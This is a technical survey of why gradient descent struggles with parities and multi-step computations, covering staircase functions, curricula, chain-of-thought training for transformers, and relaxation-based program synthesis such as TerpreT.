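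This extra training time shows up as plateaus in the learning curve. Abbe and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs, with the target x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄. The error fell in separate drops. The network learned x₁ after roughly n steps. Each of the next two terms took roughly n³ steps, and the last, which adds five bits, took roughly n⁴.

Similar staging occurs outside Boolean functions. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyzes a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs. The direction halfway between them has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2, so the trained neurons first turn toward the halfway direction and only later split apart.

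### Where the leap is a poor guide

The exponents assume that SGD sees each example once. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) explains how two gradient steps on the same batch can do much better when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on a single direction. For an example with input x and label y, the first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights, so the neuron's input for that example already contains y at the second step. The new gradient includes y² and higher powers, which may correlate with the hidden direction even if y does not. With a large enough learning rate, this can reduce the number of examples needed from a high power of n to roughly n. It doesn't help with a single parity, because the label is ±1 and y² is always 1.

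The leap is also a poor measure of difficulty if the number of relevant bits grows with n. Suppose the target is the sum of all the individual bits plus the product of half of them. Its leap is 1, since the product adds no new bits. But learning that every bit matters does not reveal which half is in the product, so the network still has to learn a parity on n/2 bits.

A staircase function can lack its lower steps, as in the sum of x₁⋯x<sub>i</sub> for all i from j to n, with the order of the bits unknown. An SQ learner can find the terms from the top down. The product of all n bits is always present, so the learner tests the n ways to remove one bit, then repeats this with the term it finds. In the 2021 paper, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on ordinary networks can't learn this function if both j and n − j grow with n. If they are right, gradient descent has to start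 from the simple terms, so it misses some functions that are easy even for a learner that uses only averages.

### Pairs, then fours, then all eight bits

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) defines a class of functions whose terms can double in length at each stage. The process for finding the terms starts with the single bits. Each round multiplies together up to D of the terms found so far, cancelling any bit that appears twice, and keeps the products that occur in the target. If this process finds every term within a given number of rounds, the function is a *hierarchical staircase* with local degree D.

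Their main example is the *deep quadratic function*. For eight bits it is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ]

The coefficients give the two-bit, four-bit and eight-bit products equal shares of the function's mean square. The first layer of a network can test all 28 pairs of bits and keep the four that correlate with the target. The second layer multiplies these pairs to find the two four-bit products, and the third multiplies those to get the product of all eight bits. This saves little with eight bits, which have only 256 possible terms. With 1,024 bits, there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible terms but only 523,776 pairs for the first layer to test.

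Ren and colleagues proved that networks with about log₂ n layers can learn this class in polynomial time when trained by layerwise coordinate descent rather than ordinary SGD. This method starts with every weight in a layer at zero and fits one weight at a time by gradient descent, holding the others fixed. It then resets small weights to zero and moves on to the next layer with fresh examples. If two products in a layer compute the same term, the one trained first accounts for that term's correlation with the target, so the duplicate's weight stays near zero. The multiplications are built into the network, and training only selects among them. For deep quadratic functions, the theorem's requirement works out to roughly n<sup>10</sup> examples per layer, ignoring logarithms.

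Networks with a constant number of layers can't even approximate deep quadratic functions if their width is polynomial in n, their activations are very smooth (such as tanh or GELU, but not ReLU), and their weight matrices don't stretch their inputs by much. For large enough n, the root-mean-square error is at least ¼, on a function whose root mean square is 1. The proof shows that such a network is close to a polynomial whose terms all have far fewer than √n bits, whereas a deep quadratic function has at least a third of its mean square in terms with √n bits or more.

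The result depends heavily on these conditions. With two hidden layers, the stretching factor can grow no faster than about n<sup>1/4096</sup>, so it must effectively stay bounded. Common random initializations satisfy this, but trained weights might not. The one-hidden-layer network that Shoshani and Shamir constructed for parity violates the conditions in two ways, because it uses ReLU and its weight matrix stretches some inputs by a factor of about n.

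Some simple algorithms also belong to the class. One is looking up a stored bit by its address. With one address bit a and two stored bits p and q, the answer is p if a = 1 and q if a = −1, which equals

½(p + q + ap − aq)

p and q help predict the answer even before the network uses the address. The terms ap and aq then extend them by one bit. With k address bits there are 2<sup>k</sup> stored bits and 4<sup>k</sup> terms, and each term that includes address bits still extends a shorter one.

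Gradient descent can therefore assemble a complex algorithm if its parts lower the loss before the rest is in place. If the answer is no better than a guess until every part works, as with parity, learning only some of the parts does not lower the loss. So far, the theorems support this only for Boolean or similarly idealized targets and for simple or purpose-built networks. Ren and colleagues leave open the problem of training all the layers together in standard architectures.

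### Stages supplied by the data

Even a single parity has useful parts if the inputs are not balanced. Suppose each bit is independent and has an average of μ instead of 0. The covariance between a k-bit parity and a single bit is then μ<sup>k−1</sup> − μ<sup>k+1</sup> if the bit belongs to the parity, and 0 if it doesn't. For a six-bit parity with μ = ½, the covariance with each of its bits is about 0.023, however many irrelevant bits there are.

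In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used a stronger bias. In half of their examples, all the bits are random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all equal, and each equals the label because their number is odd. The first gradient step then singles out the relevant bits. They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns these parities, while linear methods need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. But constructing such data requires knowing the relevant bits in advance.

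A curriculum can avoid this problem by biasing every bit equally. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies data in which a small fraction of the examples have mostly +1 bits and the rest are balanced. Gradient descent learns a parity on a fixed number of bits in about n steps when it trains on the biased examples first and then on all the data. With the same examples in random order, it takes at least about n² steps for parities on six or more bits if the biased examples make up less than about n<sup>−4</sup> of the data.

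The slower rate is proved for SGD with added noise and very large batches, of at least about n<sup>8</sup> examples in this case. The faster rate relies on training one layer at a time. In experiments, Abbe and colleagues found that the curriculum helped in a broader range of settings.

In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved that randomly shifting the inputs' averages gives most sparse Boolean functions a leap of 1, with high probability. SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can then learn any of them from about n² examples. The hardness of sparse parity therefore depends on the inputs being balanced, which may rarely be true of real data. Bias helps much less with long parities, because μ<sup>k−1</sup> shrinks exponentially as k grows.

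Training set size also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that, within 10,000 training steps, transformers learned parities more slowly when they had more data and did not fit large training sets at all. The paper uses this finding to design a curriculum.

A partly trained network can also provide the missing stage. In *distillation*, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher with 50,000 hidden neurons trained on the parity of six bits out of 100. Its accuracy rose suddenly between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Students with 100 neurons learned first from a copy of the teacher saved around that time, then from the finished teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy when the copy came from 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the rise.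 Copies from the beginning and end of the rise did not work.

In the middle of the rise, the teacher's outputs correlate with each of the six relevant bits separately, but these correlations fade as the teacher improves. Panigrahi and colleagues made the outputs close to yes-or-no answers, so the student learned mostly from which inputs the teacher got wrong. They proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed to learn a k-bit parity grows as n² for a student that uses a suitable intermediate copy of the teacher, compared with n<sup>k−1</sup> for one that uses the labels alone. A nearly perfect teacher gives almost the same signal as the labels. The theorem assumes large batches, but the experiments trained on one example at a time. The method also doesn't remove the original difficulty, because the teacher still has to learn the parity without help.

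The same approach worked on language. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the most useful intermediate copy of the teacher came from the point in training when it relied most on nearby words. Small BERT models, which fill in missing words, also became more accurate on Wikipedia and books when they learned from a series of intermediate copies.

A model can store the result of each stage itself. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to predict the parity of the first few bits, adding one bit in each phase. The model saves each result as a list of numbers that it can read in the next phase, so each phase only has to combine that result with one new bit. In tests on parities over subsets of the bits, this worked substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data.

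## Why do transformers often need the intermediate steps?

A language model can store intermediate results in the text it writes. The transformer behind it splits the input into *tokens*, such as words, digits or bits, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In each layer, *attention* adds to each vector a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. The final layer's vector for the last token determines the probability of each possible next token.

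A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it answers. If it writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass through all the layers. Researchers call intermediate steps written this way a *scratchpad* or *chain of thought*.

Some tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, seem to require intermediate steps. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this directly for series of every length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to do it by writing out the steps. In many other cases, a transformer could solve the task without a scratchpad if it had the right weights, but training on final answers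 does not find them.

### The globality barrier

Suppose a prompt lists facts such as "a implies b" and "b implies c" in random order, then asks whether a implies some other item. Each fact is an arrow in a graph, and the answer is yes if a path of arrows leads from a to that item. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) drew 24 arrows at random among 24 points. A transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but it seems to have relied on shortcuts, such as how many arrows touch each point.

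Abbe and colleagues designed a task without shortcuts. The graph is either one cycle of 2n points or two separate cycles of n points, and the model must decide whether two given points are connected. Every point has the same number of neighbors in both cases, and any n − 1 connections follow the same distribution, so a learner that uses fewer than n connections can only guess. They trained transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, and the number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with n. Once n reached 7, the smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps.

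The *globality degree* measures this kind of difficulty. It is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂<sub>X</sub>; Y) ≥ 1/n<sup>c</sup>

for some constant c. Here I is mutual information, X[S] holds the tokens at the chosen positions, P̂<sub>X</sub> records how often each token appears in the whole input, and Y is the answer. In words, k is the number of tokens the learner must combine before they reveal anything useful about the answer. It is at least n for the cycle task. For the parity of k out of n bits it is k, as long as k is at most n/2.

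Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows. They prove only that high globality prevents learning, and only for a variant with either one long cycle or three short ones. The theorem assumes exact average gradients, attention in both directions, and random starting weights that favor no position. It covers transformers with enough layers to express the solution, so the obstacle is in training.

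A scratchpad alone does not remove the obstacle, because the theorem extends to transformers that can write extra tokens but receive feedback only on the final answer. At the start of training, the model writes more or less arbitrary tokens. Changing a token would lower the loss only if it helped combine information from n connections, which the untrained model does not do. The scratchpad adds memory and computing time, but the gradient contains almost no information about what to write there.

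Teaching the steps supplies that information. For the cycle task, the model can learn to write the path one point at a time from the starting point until it reaches either the other point or the start again. Each new point depends on only a few earlier tokens, and the globality degree falls to 3. For parity, the steps can be the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃, .... Each combines the previous result with one new bit, so the globality degree is 2. Transformers learned both tasks easily when trained on these steps.

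### Learning parity two bits at a time

Parity also shows in detail how teaching the intermediate steps changes the gradient. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the parity of k bits as a tree of pairwise products, like the one in the deep quadratic function. The loss compares every intermediate result with the correct one. During training, the transformer also reads the correct earlier results instead of its own, a method known as *teacher forcing*.

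They proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient step, given somewhat more than n² examples and a large enough n. Suppose one step should multiply x<sub>i</sub> by x<sub>j</sub>. The product of x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub> and the correct result is then 1 on every example, whereas replacing x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> with any wrong pair gives a product that averages nearly zero. The gradient therefore increases attention to the two right tokens and hardly changes the rest. With 64 input bits, there are only 2,016 pairs of bits, compared with about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> sets of 32.

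Without teacher forcing, a mistake in an early step spoils the later ones. Kim and Suzuki dealt with this by blocking each level of the tree until a check on extra unlabeled inputs showed that the level below gave informative results. The transformer then learns one level per update, so it needs log₂ k updates.

In the experiments, the transformer had to find the parity of 32 bits out of 64 from 100,000 examples. Training on the final answer alone never beat guessing. Training on the intermediate results without either safeguard improved some early steps, but the final answer was still no better than a guess. Teacher forcing and the blocking method each solved the task.

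Besides giving the network room for intermediate work, the labels for these steps show it which bits belong together. The network also has a built-in function for multiplying two bits. The result therefore shows how taught steps help, but leaves open how a model could discover them.

Steps learned on short problems may also fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to write paths of 6 steps, and it failed when the test paths had 12. It succeeded when they let it use only the question and the latest state, so that it had to learn a rule for one step. With a similar change, transformers trained on up to 30 bits could find the parity of 50 to 55 bits. Transformers trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18 digits, and with a less natural input format, training on up to 4 digits was enough to reach 26.

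Huang and colleagues proved that the structure of the task also affects how long a series of actions a trained model can handle. In one kind of task, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with turns of a six-position dial. A model trained on short series of such actions can handle much longer ones. Rearrangements of several objects are harder, because many different rearrangements move an object from one given position to another. The model therefore spreads its attention over irrelevant instructions and can handle series only a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. Training it on its own solutions can then double that length in each round, up to the maximum length in their setting.

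### Functions that depend on every bit

The parity of all n bits shows that globality can't be the whole explanation. This task has no hidden subset to find, and the number of ones determines the answer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that full parity therefore has low globality. The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues thus suggests that transformers should learn it, but in practice they struggle with it.

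*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this through *average sensitivity*, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Full parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit reverses the answer. For the majority function it grows like √n, and for the function that copies the first bit it is 1.

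Attention takes averages, so flipping one bit in a long input of n bits usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, a transformer must amplify each of these small changes enough to flip the output. It can do this with large weights or with *layer normalization*, which rescales vectors to a standard size, but then small changes to the weights also have large effects.

Hahn and Rofin measured this by adding a random change of size ρ to the weights of a transformer T and taking the mean squared change in its output, written L<sub>ρ,n</sub>(T). For functions with outputs of ±1, they proved that

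lim<sub>ρ→0</sub> lim inf<sub>n→∞</sub> L<sub>ρ,n</sub>(T) ≥ lim inf<sub>n→∞</sub> as<sub>n</sub>(T)/n − ℓ·e<sup>−Ω(d)</sup>

where as<sub>n</sub> is the average sensitivity, ℓ is the number of layers and d is the width, which must be more than 12 times ℓ. In a wide network the last term is tiny, so the bound for parity is close to 1. A network that always outputs zero has the same squared error. However small the change to the weights, it ruins the solution on long enough inputs. For majority and other functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than n, the theorem gives no useful bound.

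In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of the parity solutions increased steadily with length. Solutions for majority and for copying the first bit were orders of magnitude less sharp, and their sharpness barely changed with length. With a scratchpad of running parities, each step depends only on one bit and the previous result, and the sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

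The theorem applies to very long inputs and to attention in both directions. It also describes the solutions rather than the path that training takes. Ordinary training tends to move away from minima that are too sharp for its step size, so the theorem offers a plausible explanation for the failure, but not a proof of it.

Several later papers study what a single attention layer can express. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, which rules out parity on long inputs. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity. A layer usually runs several attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that the number of heads must grow in proportion to n if the output is a linear function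 of the heads' results. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits.

With four layers, the difficulty appears to come from training. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 examples. On parity, the transformers failed to fit even the training data. Average sensitivity predicted the outcome for six of the nine tasks it covers. The transformers failed to learn the other three, including binary addition, although average sensitivity did not mark them as hard. High sensitivity therefore seems to predict failure more reliably than low sensitivity predicts success. The transformers managed a single lookup by content as inputs grew, but not chains of two or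 three.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, the main model, which had two layers with four heads each, got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of complete products. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, and a model with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better.

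The same two-layer model reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 test problems when trained with a method called *implicit chain of thought*. The training examples at first include the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the method removes eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remain. The finished model gives the product without writing any steps, so the architecture can express the algorithm even though standard training fails to reach it.

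This finding is about a particular training setup and does not show that language models in 2026 can't multiply. Larger models can do better under related training. Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that stalled at 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. That is far above 1%, although they take the stall as a sign that scale does not solve the problem.

To see what the small model missed, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub>. Each digit of the product comes from a running sum:

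t<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> + r<sub>k−1</sub>

The digit is the remainder of t<sub>k</sub> after division by 10, and the carry r<sub>k</sub> is t<sub>k</sub>/10 rounded down. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the last 1 is the carry. From right to left, they give the digits 8, 0 and 4, so the product is 408.

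Under standard training, the model quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two. It later learned the third digit from the right, but it never learned the four remaining digits in the middle. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten of the 16 products of single digits. The four unlearned digits accounted for all the remaining loss and still produced gradients, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, though a long flat stretch of the loss surface could also cause a plateau.

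Changing one input digit at a time and recording how the predictions shifted showed which digits each model used. In the standard model, some digits that should influence the middle of the product had little effect on it. In the successful model, those digits had the right influence, and the running sums could be recovered from its internal vectors with a linear formula much more accurately.

The successful model collects the products through a tree of attention. In the first layer, each head attends to just one digit from each factor and stores a combination of the two at the current position. Second-layer heads later read the pairs they need from these positions. For digit 2, the pairs include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. At the position of the input digit b₂, one first-layer head stores the pair a₁ and b₁, and another stores a₀ and b₂. The position of b₀ holds the pair a₂ and b₀. The second-layer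 heads read from both positions when the model predicts digit 2.

Bai and colleagues used this understanding to repair standard training. They added a second loss, which measures how well a linear formula can predict t<sub>k</sub> from the outputs of two second-layer heads:

L = L<sub>answer</sub> + λ · mean squared error in t<sub>k</sub>

where λ sets the weight of the second loss. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing written working. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. The running sums are still intermediate results, though, and the researchers supplied the correct values. This method teaches the steps inside the network instead of in the text.

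### Digits on a line or on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this diagnosis misidentifies the cause. In long multiplication by hand, each step involves only neighboring digits and a carry. Distant digits become a problem when a network with a fixed number of layers has to compute the answer from numbers written in a line.

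To multiply two binary numbers, Wei puts the product of bits a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> in row i and column j of a grid. At every step, values outside column 0 move one cell diagonally toward it. Each cell in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. For 3 × 3, both numbers are 11 in binary, and column 0 starts as 1, 1, 0, 0 from the lowest bit up. It then becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is binary for 9.

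A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in about 15 seconds. Its input is only the 3 × 3 neighborhood of each cell, and the procedure applies it repeatedly to the whole grid. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it got every tested product right, including those of 50 random pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

The network had a lot of help. The numbers are binary, the starting grid already contains all the products of single bits, and the training data supply the correct next grid for every step. The number of steps also grows with the length of the input, to 4,106 for 4,096 bits. In effect, each grid is a scratchpad entry, and the network is trained on every entry. Transformers with the same grid and training learned single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule repeatedly, so a better layout was not enough by itself.

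The two accounts are compatible. Wei's grid shows that long-range dependency is a property of the task, format and network together, not of multiplication itself. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), that sequence models learn addition from fewer examples if they write the answer's digits in reverse order. But the grid does not explain why standard training fails on a line of digits when the same transformer can reach 100% on that format. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, which address that question more directly, both successful methods supply intermediate results during training.

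### Finding the steps from final answers

A model can find useful steps without being shown them if its training includes easier problems. Besides parity, *Learn Your Own Thoughts* tests whether a two-layer transformer can tell which of two points is reachable from a starting point. The model again stores its intermediate results as vectors and gets feedback only on its answers. Accuracy was 99.9% when the distance to the target and the number of vectors increased together during training. It was 47.8% with all the vectors but only full-difficulty questions, and 49.0% with the easier questions but no vectors, where guessing would give 50%. This is consistent with the result on blank scratchpads, because the cycle task contains no easy questions.

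Reinforcement learning can also work from final answers alone. The model writes its own steps, and training makes the tokens it wrote more likely if they led to a reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this method on graphs made of two separate chains of n points. The model starts from a point on one chain and writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it finishes on the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise.

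Following the arrows forward is the best method, but a model could also earn a high reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the arrows if a fixed share c of the training examples start within a constant number of steps of the end. The probability of a forward step reaches 1 − ε after a training time of order n²/(cε²), even for starting points farther from the end than any in training. The theorem requires the remaining examples to start far from the end, but in experiments, training also succeeded with examples of medium difficulty.

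If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives no information about its other steps. If the chance of a jump is 10% at each step, for example, the model has a 73% chance of taking 3 steps without a jump, but only about a 0.5% chance of taking 50. Easy examples, which start near the end, therefore provide nearly all of the useful signal.

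The transformer in these proofs uses a simplified, linear form of attention, and training changes only the attention weights. The model must start with a slight preference for forward steps over backward ones, which stands in for what a language model learns before reinforcement learning. So the theorem explains how training can strengthen a weak preference, but not where that preference comes from. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning can teach a transformer functions of a few bits through a chain of thought, and includes a hardness result for training with only a final reward.

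Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, to solve systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15. Training only on that level gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained no problems as hard as the test. Training only on very easy problems did not prepare the model for the hard ones. Training only on level 15 did not lead to complete failure, which the theorem would predict for very long chains.

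## Can gradient descent find a program once it is made continuous?

Written steps help gradient descent by breaking a long computation into short ones. A more direct approach is to fix a small programming language and use training to choose the instructions, which produces readable code instead of a table of weights. But a program has no gradient, because its instructions are discrete and there is no intermediate instruction between, for example, AND and OR.

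### Turning choices into probabilities

A *continuous relaxation* fills in the space between the options. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Give each choice in the program, such as which operation a line performs or which variable it reads, one adjustable number per option. These numbers are called *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>l<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>l<sub>j</sub></sup>.
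2. Run the program on probabilities, so that every variable holds a probability for each of its possible values.
3. Use gradient descent to raise the probability of the correct outputs.
4. Round at the end, keeping only the most probable option for each choice.

Suppose a single gate could be AND, OR or XOR (exclusive or), with probability ⅓ each. If both inputs are 1, AND and OR output 1 and XOR outputs 0, so the relaxed gate outputs 1 with probability ⅔. If the right answer is 0, the gradient raises the logit for XOR and lowers the other two.

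Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, describe the real programs as isolated points in a continuous space, where a point with zero loss need not be a real program. If the only training example for the gate is that inputs 0 and 0 give 0, all three operations fit it, and so does every mixture of them. Rounding a mixture to one operation doesn't reduce accuracy on that example, but it can reduce accuracy a lot when training stops at a mixture that only roughly works. The accuracy lost in rounding is called the *discretization gap*.

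The relaxation is also usually inexact. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, copy it into y, and compute x XOR y. The answer is always 0, but a relaxed program that stores only separate probabilities for x and y does not record that they are equal, so it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Tracking every such dependence would mean considering every combination of choices, which the relaxation was meant to avoid.

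Two common techniques make training look more like running one definite program. *Gumbel-Softmax* adds random noise to the logits and divides by a temperature τ:

z<sub>k</sub> = softmax((l + g)/τ)<sub>k</sub>, where g<sub>k</sub> = −log(−log u<sub>k</sub>)

and each u<sub>k</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. With this *Gumbel noise*, option k has the largest noisy logit with probability exactly p<sub>k</sub>, so the noise amounts to drawing an option at random. The temperature sets how completely the draw wins. If two noisy logits differ by 1, the options get 73% and 27% of the weight at τ = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at τ = 0.1. Training usually starts warm and cools down.

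The *straight-through estimator* picks one option to compute the output, then computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted mix of options. The gradient is therefore biased, because it belongs to a slightly different function from the one that produced the loss. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, preferred Gumbel-Softmax because it trained more stably, although lowering its temperature too fast badly hurt their results.

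### Islands in a ring of bits

*TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) is the classic test of this approach. It presents TerpreT, a language for describing program-search problems. A researcher specifies the programming language and the input-output examples once, and can then try gradient descent or any of three conventional solvers on the same problem.

Gaunt and colleagues invented a puzzle with an obvious answer, the *parity chain*, to see how gradient descent fails. The puzzle has K bits arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0, and every pair of neighbors has even parity, meaning the two bits are equal, so all the bits are 0. Unlike the parity-learning tasks, this puzzle has no hidden subset to find, and each parity constraint involves only two bits.

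Let μ<sub>i</sub> be the probability that bit i is 1. The relaxed program gives two neighbors this probability of being equal:

μ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i+1</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>i</sub>)(1 − μ<sub>i+1</sub>)

The loss adds up minus the logarithm of this number around the ring.

For K = 4, the gradient is zero at the point (0, ½, 1, ½), with bits numbered from 0. Bit 1 sits between a 0 and a 1, so the two loss terms that involve it are −log(1 − μ₁) − log μ₁. Their slope is 1/(1 − μ₁) − 1/μ₁, which is 2 − 2 = 0 at μ₁ = ½ because the effects of the two neighbors cancel. The same is true of bit 3. Bit 2 has two neighbors at ½, so it matches each with probability ½ whatever its own value, and its slope is also zero. The loss at this point is 4 log 2, or about 2.77, while the correct solution has a loss of 0.

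Longer rings have many such points, with islands of ones in a sea of zeros and an undecided bit at each shore. Gaunt and colleagues proved that there are at least 2<sup>(K−1)/2</sup> of them, which is more than 46,000 for K = 32. They then measured how often descent found the answer:

| Ring length K | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
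| Best of 100 tuned settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

The plain figures come from 100 random starts at each length. The tuned runs added tricks such as gradient noise and an early bonus for staying undecided. The 80% at K = 64 is a fluke from one setting where the random start hardly mattered, and the average over all settings at that length was 1%.

No plain run got stuck at the stuck point for K = 4. Gaunt and colleagues prove only that the gradient is zero at these points, which they call local optima. At K = 4 the loss can still go down, from 2.77 to 2.75, by moving to (0, 0.45, 0.9, 0.45). An island of two ones, such as (0, ½, 1, 1, ½) on a ring of five, is a real trap because weakening either one makes it disagree with the other, which raises the loss more than any gain at the island's edges lowers it. Bigger rings have room for bigger islands, which probably explains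 much of the decline.

### The full adder

The main comparison used twelve small programs, written for a Turing machine, Boolean circuits and two simple machine languages. Gradient descent's poor performance was most striking on the *full adder*, a circuit that adds three bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. Gaunt and colleagues allowed five gates in sequence, each with one of five operations, reading from and writing to four wires. That makes about three trillion possible circuits. The eight examples covered every possible input.

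Gradient descent ran from 20 random starts with each of 120 settings, and none of the 2,400 runs found the circuit. With five times as much training per run, three of the 2,400 did. An *SMT solver*, which treats the unknown choices as variables and the examples as constraints on them, found a correct circuit in 1.9 seconds on its only attempt.

A solver like this can rule out many programs at once. If two earlier choices and XOR for the last gate together contradict one example, the solver rules out every circuit with those three choices. Gradient descent gets only a slope, computed on a blend of circuits that may not behave like any one of them.

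Descent did better on some of the other tasks. In all 20 plain runs, it learned a Turing machine that inverts a string of bits, but its success rate averaged over all the tuned settings was only 51%. For a machine that subtracts one from a binary number, it succeeded in 5% of plain runs and 25% of runs with the best settings. On one task, lowering every number in an array by one, descent succeeded in 5% of runs with the best settings, while the SMT solver reached its four-hour limit without a solution. Only Sketch, a specialized program-synthesis system, solved all twelve tasks. No method found a program that merges two sorted lists, even after 40 hours.

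### Why spare parts help

One TerpreT experiment was more encouraging for gradient descent, and it may matter more for neural networks than the benchmark does. Gradient descent had to build a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. It succeeded from 36% of 100 random starts with two gates and two wires, the minimum needed, and from 60% with three of each.

The larger problem has 30 dimensions instead of 14, so it would be harder for a solver that enumerates possibilities. But the extra dimensions seem to give gradient descent ways around obstacles. In one typical failure of the smaller circuit, the first gate put equal weight on two wires and stayed there. The larger circuit's learning curves had more temporary plateaus, which suggests that some local minima had become saddle points, which training can eventually escape.

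The same was true of the full adder. Gradient descent succeeded more often as Gaunt and colleagues added gates and wires beyond the minimum. Its expected time to a solution did not clearly increase, while Sketch generally slowed down as the problem grew. The researchers could then delete the gates that did nothing.

Adding parts also increases the number of correct circuits. The minimal NAND problem has one solution and the larger one has several, so part of the gain could come from the larger number of solutions. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

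Either would help explain why large networks fare better than minimal programs. An ordinary network has far more neurons than its final algorithm needs, whereas the TerpreT benchmarks deliberately provided barely enough resources for a solution. The ten-digit adders on AdderBoard show a similar pattern, since people and AI agents could build working adders by setting weights by hand in networks much smaller than the smallest that anyone had trained. Gaunt and colleagues speculated that extra room also helped an earlier system solve problems that theirs could not. That system ran all its instructions at every step and used a neural network to choose how to connect them, which left room to develop several hypotheses at once. Differentiable logic gate networks apply the relaxation to circuits with many gates.

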